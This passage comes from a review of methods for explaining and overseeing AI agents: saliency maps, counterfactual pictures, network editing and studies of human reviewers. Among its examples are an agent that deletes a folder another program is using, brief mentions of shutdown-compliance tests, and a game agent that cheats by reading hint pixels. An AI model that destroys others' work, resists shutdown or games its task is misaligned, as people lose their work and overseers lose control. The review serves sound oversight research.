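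The generator can also make mistakes. Generative models often lose small objects, and Olson and colleagues had to adjust the training so that the generator kept bullets in the image. If it dropped a bullet by accident, a reviewer would probably think the bullet was the reason the agent moved.

As an alternative, they searched recorded games for the most similar real frame in which the agent chose $a'$. Even with 25 million frames to choose from, the nearest one was not always close.

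### Attribution to learned features

Reviewers usually want to know about objects, such as enemies and coins, while the methods above score pixels or patches. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) looks inside an agent's network for patterns that correspond to objects. The agent plays CoinRun, a game where it must jump over buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. It receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and has no memory. It chooses an action and also estimates its chance of completing the level.

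The researchers worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern and records how strongly that pattern appears at each place in the image. If $A(x)$ stands for these responses and $F$ for the rest of the network, the attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha.$$

This method also uses integrated gradients, but applies it to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. The scores add up to the agent's estimate minus the estimate it would give if every response in that layer were zero. A statistical technique then groups the channels into a few features, which the researchers labelled from the image patches that triggered them most strongly. The display marks each feature in its own colour and shows whether it raised or lowered the estimate.

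The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared the agent couldn't avoid it. The agent had no memory, so it couldn't account for the buzzsaw once that information was no longer being delivered.

They also found misperceptions by searching for steps where the agent's estimate was unusually far off. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had triggered the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own crouching figure had triggered the buzzsaw feature. A recording of the input could not have revealed these errors, since nothing was missing from it. The errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

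Even with good labels, the scores can mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If seeing the end should raise the estimate by two percentage points, a network might add one for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The estimate would be the same either way, but in the second case the display would make walls look like a hazard.

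### Blinding the agent to one hazard

If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave the rest of its play alone. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the network. They represented the feature as a direction $v$ among the 32 channels and multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\|v\|^2},$$

which removes that direction from everything the later layers receive. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws, to see how an agent with no sight of them at all would do. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

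| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the predicted effect, which is much stronger evidence than a map that only looks plausible. There were also extra collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn round.

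But the blinded agent still avoided many buzzsaws. The edit caused only about two-fifths of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws did, and further editing could raise that to only roughly half without damaging the agent's other abilities. The agent must also have detected buzzsaws in some way that the display did not show. So if a hazard isn't highlighted, a reviewer can't conclude that the agent missed it.

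The method also needed a varied game. When the researchers trained an agent on 100 fixed levels, it seemed to memorise them, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

### Moving the objects in a game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that based a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

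They then tested three of their own explanations that saliency maps seemed to support. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. The game drew the new frame itself, so the agent received an image that the game could produce. Blurring a patch creates an image that could never occur in play, and a network's response to that image may reveal little about how the network normally behaves.

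In Breakout, players clear bricks with a ball, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. A tunnel tends to be bright on the saliency map. The tunnel may well have mattered in that frame, but its brightness doesn't establish that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. If it had, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be just as bright. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel faded on the map, and moving the ball and paddle across as well did not make the pattern symmetrical.

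The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's results, usually because it died early, so a reviewer could have learned from the map that the score mattered. The reviewer could not have learned how the agent was using the score, because its saliency stayed much the same even though the changes did different amounts of harm. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

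The third explanation came from videos in which enemies seemed to light up as they got close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation stayed between -0.07 and 0.07. The pattern was an illusion that people would easily believe if they expected an agent to watch for nearby enemies.

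Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them. They recommend stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all, using image classifiers rather than agents. They made a map for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output and remaking the map after each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it learned, so if the map still looked the same, it couldn't have been showing what the network had learned.

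Plain gradients changed substantially, as did Grad-CAM, which makes coarser maps from a late layer. Guided backpropagation barely changed. It is a variant of the gradient method that makes cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones.

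They found similar problems when they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, can produce pictures much like those of some saliency methods. People find such pictures convincing because objects have edges.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that these results depend partly on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map from a random network might highlight it too, even if the method works. They built tasks in which a picture could contain both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld think the test may be too weak to separate good methods from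 bad ones, but they don't take their results as proof that guided backpropagation is reliable. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the test to five methods that alter the input and rerun the agent. They used 1,000 frames from each of four games. Most of the methods did well, but maps from the blur method changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice.

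The problem was the scoring formula. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the action the agent had chosen made the maps far more sensitive to the output layer. The last row of the table of invented outputs shows how the original formula can go wrong. These agents' outputs estimate the reward that will follow each action. A blur that makes the whole situation look worse can lower all the estimates together, and the original formula then marks the blurred area as important even if the agent's choice stays the same.

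Huber and colleagues also measured how well each map identified the pixels that mattered. They started from a completely obscured frame and restored 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should recover quickly.

No method did well in every test. Methods that black out parts of the frame scored well when the obscured frame was black and poorly when it was random noise. With random noise, random maps beat all five methods in two games at identifying what favoured the chosen action. Some methods overtook the random maps after the researchers changed the kind of alteration. The best method for explaining the agent's choice also differed from the best method for explaining how good the agent judged the situation to be. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a map measures and how the method behind it altered the frame.

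### Comparing maps across agents and over training

Some researchers have tried to get more reliable information from saliency maps by comparing many of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared blur maps with a model that predicts where expert human players would look in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020). They wanted to know whether an agent fails because it overlooks something or because it decides badly about something it has registered.

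For each of five games, the researchers collected 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary play, which suggests it was overlooking enemies. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze in these frames. In one of them, the agent's map highlighted the approaching ghost, as the human model did, but the agent ran into it anyway.

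Reviewers often need to tell whether an agent didn't use a piece of information or used it badly. Comparing maps of what the agent used with human gaze can help, but this assumes that gaze shows what matters, and people can keep track of objects without looking at them. Maps from untrained networks already had a correlation of 0.17 with human gaze, compared with 0.32 after training, so some of the resemblance doesn't come from learning.

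Beylier and colleagues designed their method with the earlier criticisms in mind. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and repeat this throughout training. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the result must come from the network's weights rather than from edges in the picture. They then change the game to test the conclusions they drew from the maps.

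In Breakout, relevance shifted towards the ball and paddle early on in agents trained with four different algorithms. Later, the bricks came to account for about 60% of relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. If the saliency maps were right, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. Their scores collapsed when the colour changed, while the A2C and PPO agents were barely affected. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any agent. Three other saliency methods also showed the main differences between algorithms.

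In a second experiment, Pong had an extra ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps still gave it some weight, and the agents went on to hit it in some of the trials where they could reach either ball but not both. The score alone would not have revealed this.

The third is harder to interpret. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. The maps suggested that the agent relied more on sensing its own joints than on sight, presumably because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons more weight. But they also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in training. Hiding the buttons from the original agents would have tested more directly whether they needed to see them.

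All of this depends on someone labelling the objects beforehand. An agent may also respond to something other than an object, such as the distance between two objects, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss this.

### Rerunning a language model's step

Gradients and relevance propagation require access to the network's weights, which companies that build agents on hosted models usually don't have. If they have kept the full input, however, they can test directly whether the agent used a particular item. They remove or change that item, run the same step many times and compare how often the action recurs. If the agent takes the action in a share $p$ of $n$ runs with the original input, and in a share $p'$ of $n$ runs with the altered one, the estimated effect of the item is $p - p'$, with a standard error of

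$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{p'(1-p')}{n}}.$$

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun shows very little. A fair comparison also requires some care:

- Developers should rerun the original input as well, since the action in the log is only one sample and the provider may have changed the model since.
- The model has to write its reasoning for that step afresh. If the old reasoning stays in the input and mentions the item, the information is still there.
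- Software should intercept the action instead of carrying it out, and developers should decide beforehand what counts as the same action. Moving a folder to the bin, for example, is not the same as deleting it permanently.

The following figures are invented. They are for the version of the deleted-folder case where the listing contained a lock file, which showed that a program was using the folder. The studio reruns the step 200 times with each version of the input.

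| Version of the input | Deletions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 124 (62%) |
| Lock file removed | 130 (65%) |
| Lock file replaced by an ordinary file | 128 (64%) |
| Folder renamed from "cache_old" to "night_render" | 18 (9%) |
| Sentence added: "A program is using this folder" | 8 (4%) |

Removing the lock file raised the deletion rate by three percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about nine, so the lock file may have had a small effect or none. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 2,000 runs of each version. The folder's name clearly mattered, since changing it cut the deletion rate by 53 points.

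The first three rows alone don't show whether the agent overlooked the lock file or understood it and didn't care about the colleague's work. Either kind of agent would delete the folder about as often with the lock file as without it. In the last row, the agent almost always stopped after a plain warning. An agent that didn't care would probably have kept deleting, so this one seems to have missed what the lock file meant. However, it might be careful only when a warning is so obvious that it looks like a test.

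Some of the studies described earlier used the same kind of comparison. In 2026, Sethi and colleagues varied the status of a failed tool's reply, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's team rewrote the instructions in its shutdown test. That rewrite changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which words made the difference. Schlatter and colleagues came closer to isolating them by comparing different clarifications of the instruction to allow a shutdown. These studies reran whole tasks, but starting from one saved step, as *MIRAGE-Bench* does, makes it easier to hold everything else constant.

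The altered input may look unnatural, a problem Atrey and colleagues also raised about blurred frames. If a listing gives a total of 14 files but shows only 13 after the edit, the agent may react to the mismatch. Replacing an item with something ordinary of about the same length is usually safer than deleting it. The two lock-file edits in the example gave similar results, which suggests the gap itself had little effect there.

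Redundant cues are harder to identify. Suppose the listing contains a lock file and a separate command shows a program reading from the folder. If either is enough to stop the agent, removing one at a time will make both look irrelevant, just as the CoinRun agent kept avoiding buzzsaws after losing its main way of detecting them. To find such cues, developers have to remove items in combination, and ten items can be kept or removed in 1,024 ways.

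The cost rises quickly. With an input of 50,000 tokens, the 1,000 runs in the example would use 50 million tokens to examine a single step. Developers can save money by removing large blocks first and then dividing only those whose removal makes a difference, but they would miss two redundant cues in separate blocks.

The test also measures how the agent tends to behave, not what happened in a particular run. Suppose an agent deletes the folder in 12% of runs with a warning and 64% of runs without it. The agent clearly uses the warning most of the time. But if the run being investigated was one of the 12%, the reruns can't show whether the agent overlooked the warning that time or took it into account and deleted the folder anyway.

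## Studies of people reviewing game-playing agents

A display can describe an agent correctly without helping the person looking at it. To test whether displays help, researchers have asked people to predict an agent's next action, describe its strategy or work out what is wrong with it. Most of these studies use simple video games, because a researcher can build a game-playing agent with a known fault or goal and then check people's answers against it. A display that helps with one task may be useless for another, so it matters which task each study used.

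### An agent that could not see its own ship

In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind barriers. Olson and colleagues trained one agent on the normal picture and another on a picture that hid the ship it was steering. The second agent needed 160 million game steps of training, far more than the normal agent, but reached nearly the same average score.

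The researchers chose this fault after trying several others. An agent that could see only half of the screen played only in that half, which people noticed at once. One that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from the agent's view made no difference, because it learned where they were, and an agent that could not see the aliens never learned to play well.

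Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a full game by each agent. They then said which agent's sensors were malfunctioning, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent. Beside each screenshot were a second picture in which the agent would have acted differently and a copy of the original with the changes highlighted. For each screenshot, people ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the two questions about the malfunction again.

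For 30 people, the second picture was a counterfactual state produced by a generative model. The other 30 saw a nearest-neighbour example, the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently.

| Answers (30 people per group) | Generated pictures: before | Generated pictures: after | Nearest neighbours: before | Nearest neighbours: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
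| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the fault | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

People learned very little from the videos. Only 36 of the 60 picked the faulty agent, and nobody identified the fault, although random guessing would have given about seven correct diagnoses. People probably assumed that an agent that steered a ship so well could see it.

The generated pictures exposed the fault because the ship never moved in those made for the faulty agent. The ship's position had no effect on that agent's actions, so the generator could get a different action without moving the ship. For the normal agent, the generator often had to move it. The nearest-neighbour frames hid this difference. They were real moments from the game, and the ship was often in a different place, so its position seemed to have influenced the faulty agent. The frames accurately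 showed the state of the game but not the agent's observation, because they included a ship that the agent had never received as input.

Many of the nearest neighbours also differed from the original in irrelevant ways, such as having extra aliens or showing a game that had just restarted. In a separate test, 30 people rated the realism of single images from 1 to 6, giving real frames an average of 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. The generated images were therefore more useful even though they looked less realistic. The researchers conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation".

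The nearest-neighbour group had the same practice and the same chart but did not improve, so practice alone can't explain the other group's improvement. After the displays, the two groups differed by 43 percentage points in how often they picked the faulty agent, with a margin of error of about 21 points. But the researchers used a stronger generator setting for the faulty agent than for most others, to make the changes easier to see. The task was also easier than most real reviews, because people knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four.

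Every group watched the ordinary colour game, with the ship visible, and none saw the masked input that the faulty agent received. A display of that input would have had a blank area where the ship should be, and many people would probably have noticed it within seconds. Because the study didn't test this simplest display, it can't show whether the generated pictures offer anything that a copy of the input would not.

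They might do so for a different fault. Suppose an agent received the ship's position but had never learned to use it. A copy of its input would look normal, while the generated pictures would again leave the ship where it was. The pictures would look much the same if the position had never reached the agent, a problem that needs a different repair. A reviewer with both displays could tell the two faults apart.

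### Spotting an agent that cheats

Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether people could find a planted weakness, using the control agents and the agents described earlier that had learned to rely on hint pixels. They asked people which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. The right answer was the control agent, because the hint-reading agent would presumably fail without its hints.

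The researchers showed 31 students videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 15 chose the hint-reading agent, 11 chose the control agent and 5 couldn't tell. With the maps, 8 chose the hint-reading agent, 18 chose the control agent and 5 couldn't tell.

The maps had a clearer effect when the students had to name the information each agent mainly used. After watching the plain videos, 21 students thought the hint-reading agent relied on the ball. With the maps, 21 correctly chose the hint pixels. Some of the others still chose the ball because the map also highlighted it in some frames.

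More students therefore identified the hint pixels than concluded that the agent using them was less robust. To reach that conclusion, they also had to realise that the hints would not always be there. A map can't show this, and reviewers of more complicated agents would often have to work it out without knowing what the highlighted item was for.

Every student saw the plain videos first, so some might have changed their minds on a second viewing anyway. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how many.

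### Predicting the next action

Predicting what an agent will do is harder than spotting a planted fault, because the answer may depend on several objects at once. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested 40 people on Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Their saliency maps shaded whole objects by whether each raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward.

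The researchers first tested whether people could read saliency maps. People watched a five-second clip, then saw three frames of a saliency map and judged whether it came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the test to 65.5% in the second, so some of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

In the prediction test, everyone watched clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and half saw the matching saliency maps. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves correctly and the saliency group 58.0%. The margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

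The results also differed widely between clips, which the average doesn't show. In one clip, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to go for the cherry, as a person probably would. In the saliency group, 60% correctly predicted that it would carry on down. The saliency group also did significantly better on one other clip, and the screenshot group did significantly better on a third. Iyer and colleagues suggest finding out in advance which situations people misread from screenshots, since a map might help in those situations.

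Neither group saw both the saliency maps and the screenshots, so the equal scores do not show whether adding a map to a screenshot would help. The maps left out the walls and made objects hard to identify, while the screenshots did not show what influenced the agent's decisions.

A larger experiment did combine displays. For *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) built a game in which the agent controls a tank and chooses one object to attack at each of 14 decision points. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied artificial intelligence, could all see the game map and the score. One group saw only these, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw all of them. *Reward bars* show how many points of each kind the agent expects from each possible action, such as points for destroying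 an enemy fort or a penalty for damage to a friendly city.

At each decision point, people predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation for it. The displays could therefore help only by teaching people something they could apply to later decisions. There is no sign that they did, because no group's predictions improved over the session.

The best display also depended on the situation. At three decision points, people with both displays made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. At one of them, a person with neither display correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A person with both displays tried to weigh the agent's own health, which side each object was on and how much health the enemies had, and guessed wrong. Another person with both displays wrote, "It was confusing all around to figure out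 the main factor".

Reward bars did help people predict one odd behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city. The two groups that saw reward bars did better, perhaps because none of the six kinds of reward on the bars was for tanks.

### Describing how the agent works

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked every participant to describe the agent's method. They graded the descriptions, giving up to 25% for each of four ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, and adding or deducting small amounts for finer points. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 percentage points between those two groups.

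The researchers also pooled the groups to look at each display separately. People who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't. People who saw saliency maps also scored higher than people who didn't, but the difference was weaker, with a p-value of 0.086. If the maps had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise in about 9% of such experiments.

People learned different things from the two displays. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. The reward bars also showed a mistake in the agent's predictions. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it still predicted that it would lose points that way after the random attacks stopped. Only eight people described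 this mistake, and all of them had seen reward bars.

A copy of the agent's input would not show that mistake, and a saliency map could at most hint at it. The mistake concerns what the agent expected to happen, which is closer to belief than to delivery or use. The bars could show it because this agent estimated each kind of reward separately, which most agents don't do.

This extra understanding took more effort, and people who saw reward bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps. The group with both displays also felt short of time, though everyone had eight minutes for most decisions. Reviewers with many runs to review might therefore do worse with both displays than this group did.

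### Choosing which moments to show

People reviewing a long run can't watch all of it, so somebody has to choose what they see. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, propose an algorithm that picks the moments at which the agent's choice of action matters most. It relies on the agent's own estimates. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The importance of the state is then

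$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the best and the worst action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the agent through 50 games and calculates $I(s)$ at every step.
2. It keeps a list of the five most important moments so far. When a more important one comes up, it replaces the least important one on the list.
3. It saves a clip of 40 steps around each moment, so that people can see what led up to it and what followed. It also leaves a gap after each clip to stop them from overlapping.

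The five moments can be nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new moment is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the method with three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The better-trained agents scored higher on average, but the clips did not show the score. People saw clips of two agents at a time and chose the agent they would want to play for them. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice.

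In an experiment with 40 people, the odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, because the best agent took more risks early on and people judged it worse for that. A reviewer who watches a run from the beginning but has to stop before the end for lack of time could make the same mistake.

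In a second experiment, with 48 people, the advantage over random clips was even larger. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people tell the two weakest agents apart better than the original version did, and this was the hardest comparison.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, highlights helped people compare the two strongest agents significantly more accurately than random clips did, but didn't make them more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't tell what a short summary has left out. If so, asking reviewers won't show whether they have seen enough.

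The researchers also point out that a weak agent may not recognise which moments are important, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for mistakes. In the deleted-folder case, an agent that did not know the folder was in use would have expected little harm from deleting it. A summary based on the agent's own estimates could easily leave the deletion out.

### Highlights with and without saliency maps

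Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to test whether people benefit more from well-chosen moments or from saliency maps. They first had to change the importance formula to use the gap between an agent's estimates for its best and second-best actions, instead of its best and worst. Their agents had nine actions, some of which did the same thing, and two of the three agents were strongly biased against some of those actions. An agent's estimate for an action it has rarely tried can be far too low, which makes the gap between best and worst meaningless.

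The invented estimates below, for a simpler game with four actions, show how the two formulas differ.

| Situation | Up | Down | Left | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing nearby | 210 | 205 | 208 | 206 | 5 | 2 |
| A ghost on the right | 200 | 198 | 195 | 20 | 180 | 2 |
| Only one way out | 190 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 175 | 165 |

Both formulas skip the quiet moment and pick the one with a single way out. Only the original also picks the moment when the agent has one bad move to avoid. The new formula can also underrate a moment when two actions are duplicates. If "left" and "up-left" have the same effect and are the only escape from a ghost, the gap between their values is close to zero, so the moment scores as unimportant.

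The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. One received the game's normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers divided 133 people into four groups. Each group saw clips of either random or important moments, with or without a green saliency map. People described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for relevant objects and losing them for irrelevant ones. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents.

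| Average result | Random moments | Random moments with saliency | Important moments | Important moments with saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking relevant objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Showing people important moments rather than random ones significantly improved their object scores, both with and without saliency maps. It also improved their choices between agents, but significantly so only in the groups without maps. Saliency maps did not significantly improve any result. They came closest with random moments, where they raised correct choices by 11 points. They may also have helped people who saw important moments describe the agents' strategies better, mostly by showing that the agents relied on what was close to Pac-Man.

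Saliency maps seem to have done harm in one comparison, where adding them to random moments cut the object score by about half. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved results, and got a p-value of 0.965. The same test for a decline would have given about 0.035. This is one comparison among several, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra overlay is harmless.

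The maps may have helped so little for several reasons. Most people did not mention them when explaining their answers. Some people in pilot tests thought an agent was good because its map highlighted many areas, when the agent had not yet learned which ones mattered. The maps also changed too little when the researchers randomised the network's last layers, which choose between actions, so they could not show clearly why the agent chose one action over another. A better saliency method might have produced better results.

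### Using counterfactual pictures to explain strategy

The fault in the Space Invaders study had an unusually simple sign: people only had to notice that the ship never changed. To understand a strategy, people also need to know what change to an object would make the agent act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism and offers a method meant for the harder task.

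Suppose Pac-Man takes a long route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to find the shorter route. If it takes the short route in a counterfactual picture without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the long route. Reviewers of other agents also have to judge whether an action served an aim or was a mistake.

The method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose in each. It then trains a generator to turn a frame from one set into one that belongs in another, much as image software might turn a horse into a zebra while leaving the background alone. A separate penalty discourages unnecessary changes. The training data excludes random actions and duplicate frames, and contains equal numbers of examples for each action. The method requires only the agent's inputs and actions, whereas the earlier method also required access to the inside of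 the agent's network.

The researchers tested the pictures by asking people to review three Pac-Man agents. One had learned to hunt blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to stay alive. People had to work out each agent's strategy and choose the right agent for surviving or for scoring points. The new method gave the best results for working out strategies. The abstract mentions no such benefit for choosing between agents, and according to the introduction, the study also found shortcomings in current counterfactual explanations.

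A reviewer who can tell what an agent is trying to do may not be able to judge how well it does it, and vice versa. An auditor who wants to know an agent's goal may therefore need a different display from a manager choosing which agent to use.

### Judging whether an update helped

Reviewers who train agents face another question after they have given feedback: is the new version better than the old one? Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, express this as whether

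$$V^H(\pi_{t+1}) > V^H(\pi_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the old policy, $\pi_{t+1}$ is the new one, and $V^H$ is the total reward a policy can expect under the person's own preferences, with later rewards counting for less.

In the study, an agent moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then searched a small bank of trained policies for the one that best matched all the corrections so far. The new policy could be worse than the old one, and the researchers told people this.

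One group learned only that the agent had changed. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where it had given feedback, another on a randomly chosen board, and the last on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

Showing people the board with the largest difference significantly improved their judgement of whether an update had helped. The benefit was greatest when the new policy was worse, which the researchers had expected because people tend to assume that their feedback has helped. People who saw this board also formed better-calibrated trust in the agent. At the end of the study, all participants decided whether to let the agent play a round for them, with a bonus that depended on its score.

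To find the most revealing board, the software needed the number of points each policy would score. Developers with a reliable score for what people want could compare the two policies' averages without a human judge. Developers without such a score could look for situations in which the policies take different actions, but some of those differences would not matter.

The most revealing board can also be unrepresentative. Suppose an update gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 points on the eighteenth. The update gains 2.5 points in total, but the demonstration would show the one board where it does worse. A reviewer might reasonably reject the update if the large loss were dangerous, but would need to know how unusual that board was.

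### From simple games to current agents

None of these studies compared people who saw an agent's observations with people who did not. In most of the Atari studies, everyone watched the ordinary game in colour, while the agents received small grey frames. Amir and Amir's agents received only seven numerical features, but people judged them from clips of the maze. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, even the group without explanations had a map containing much the same information as the agent's input. The studies therefore tested ways of adding to or selecting from a view of the game that people already had.

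The prediction task by Iyer and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of showing people only the agent's input. Their agent received the colour screen and extra layers marking where each type of object was, so the screenshots showed much of its input. People with screenshots predicted its moves about as well as people with saliency maps, which gives developers some reason to try a readable copy of the input before building anything more elaborate.

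The saliency maps and counterfactual pictures worked best when the answer was a single object, such as the hidden ship or the hint pixels, and were less reliable when people had to weigh several things at once. Choosing good examples helped in every study that tested it, whether they were important moments, relevant counterfactual pictures or revealing boards. This finding depends more on how people learn from examples than on the kind of network that produced them, so it has a fair chance of applying to other agents.

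The details of the displays are less likely to carry over to language-model agents. The networks in these games were tiny by current standards, and each part of the tank agent had a single hidden layer of 64 units. The agents chose from a handful of actions, and people could take in a whole frame at a glance. A language-model agent may receive tens of thousands of words before a single action, and its possible actions include any command it can write. It usually has no $Q(s,a)$ that an algorithm could use to rank moments, but unlike the game-playing agents, it often writes out reasoning that a reviewer can read.

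The participants in these studies were mostly students and online workers who had learned about the displays a few minutes earlier. Professional reviewers would have more practice, and the rising scores in the matching test suggest that practice helps. But they would lack some of the help the participants had, such as knowing that exactly one of two agents was faulty or having a list of four possible faults.

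These experiments also provide little evidence about how well people can detect bad intent. The agents had learned to pursue different things, such as pills or ghosts, but none had a reason to hide its aim, and participants didn't have to judge whether an agent had done harm on purpose. The closest task was describing the agents' strategies, where the choice of which moments to show helped more than saliency maps did.

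## Studies of people reviewing web and coding agents

People who review a web or coding agent usually want to know whether its work is right, but the record behind a single answer can run to dozens of steps. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses user-reported failures, recommends showing people screenshots or short video replays so that they can check how the agent did the task. Other researchers tested similar displays in 2026 and found that people often worked faster with them but weren't clearly better at finding mistakes.

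### Errors that people missed in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser, runs code and manages files. Its display lists the agent's plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions. Clicking on an action opens the matching stored screenshot.

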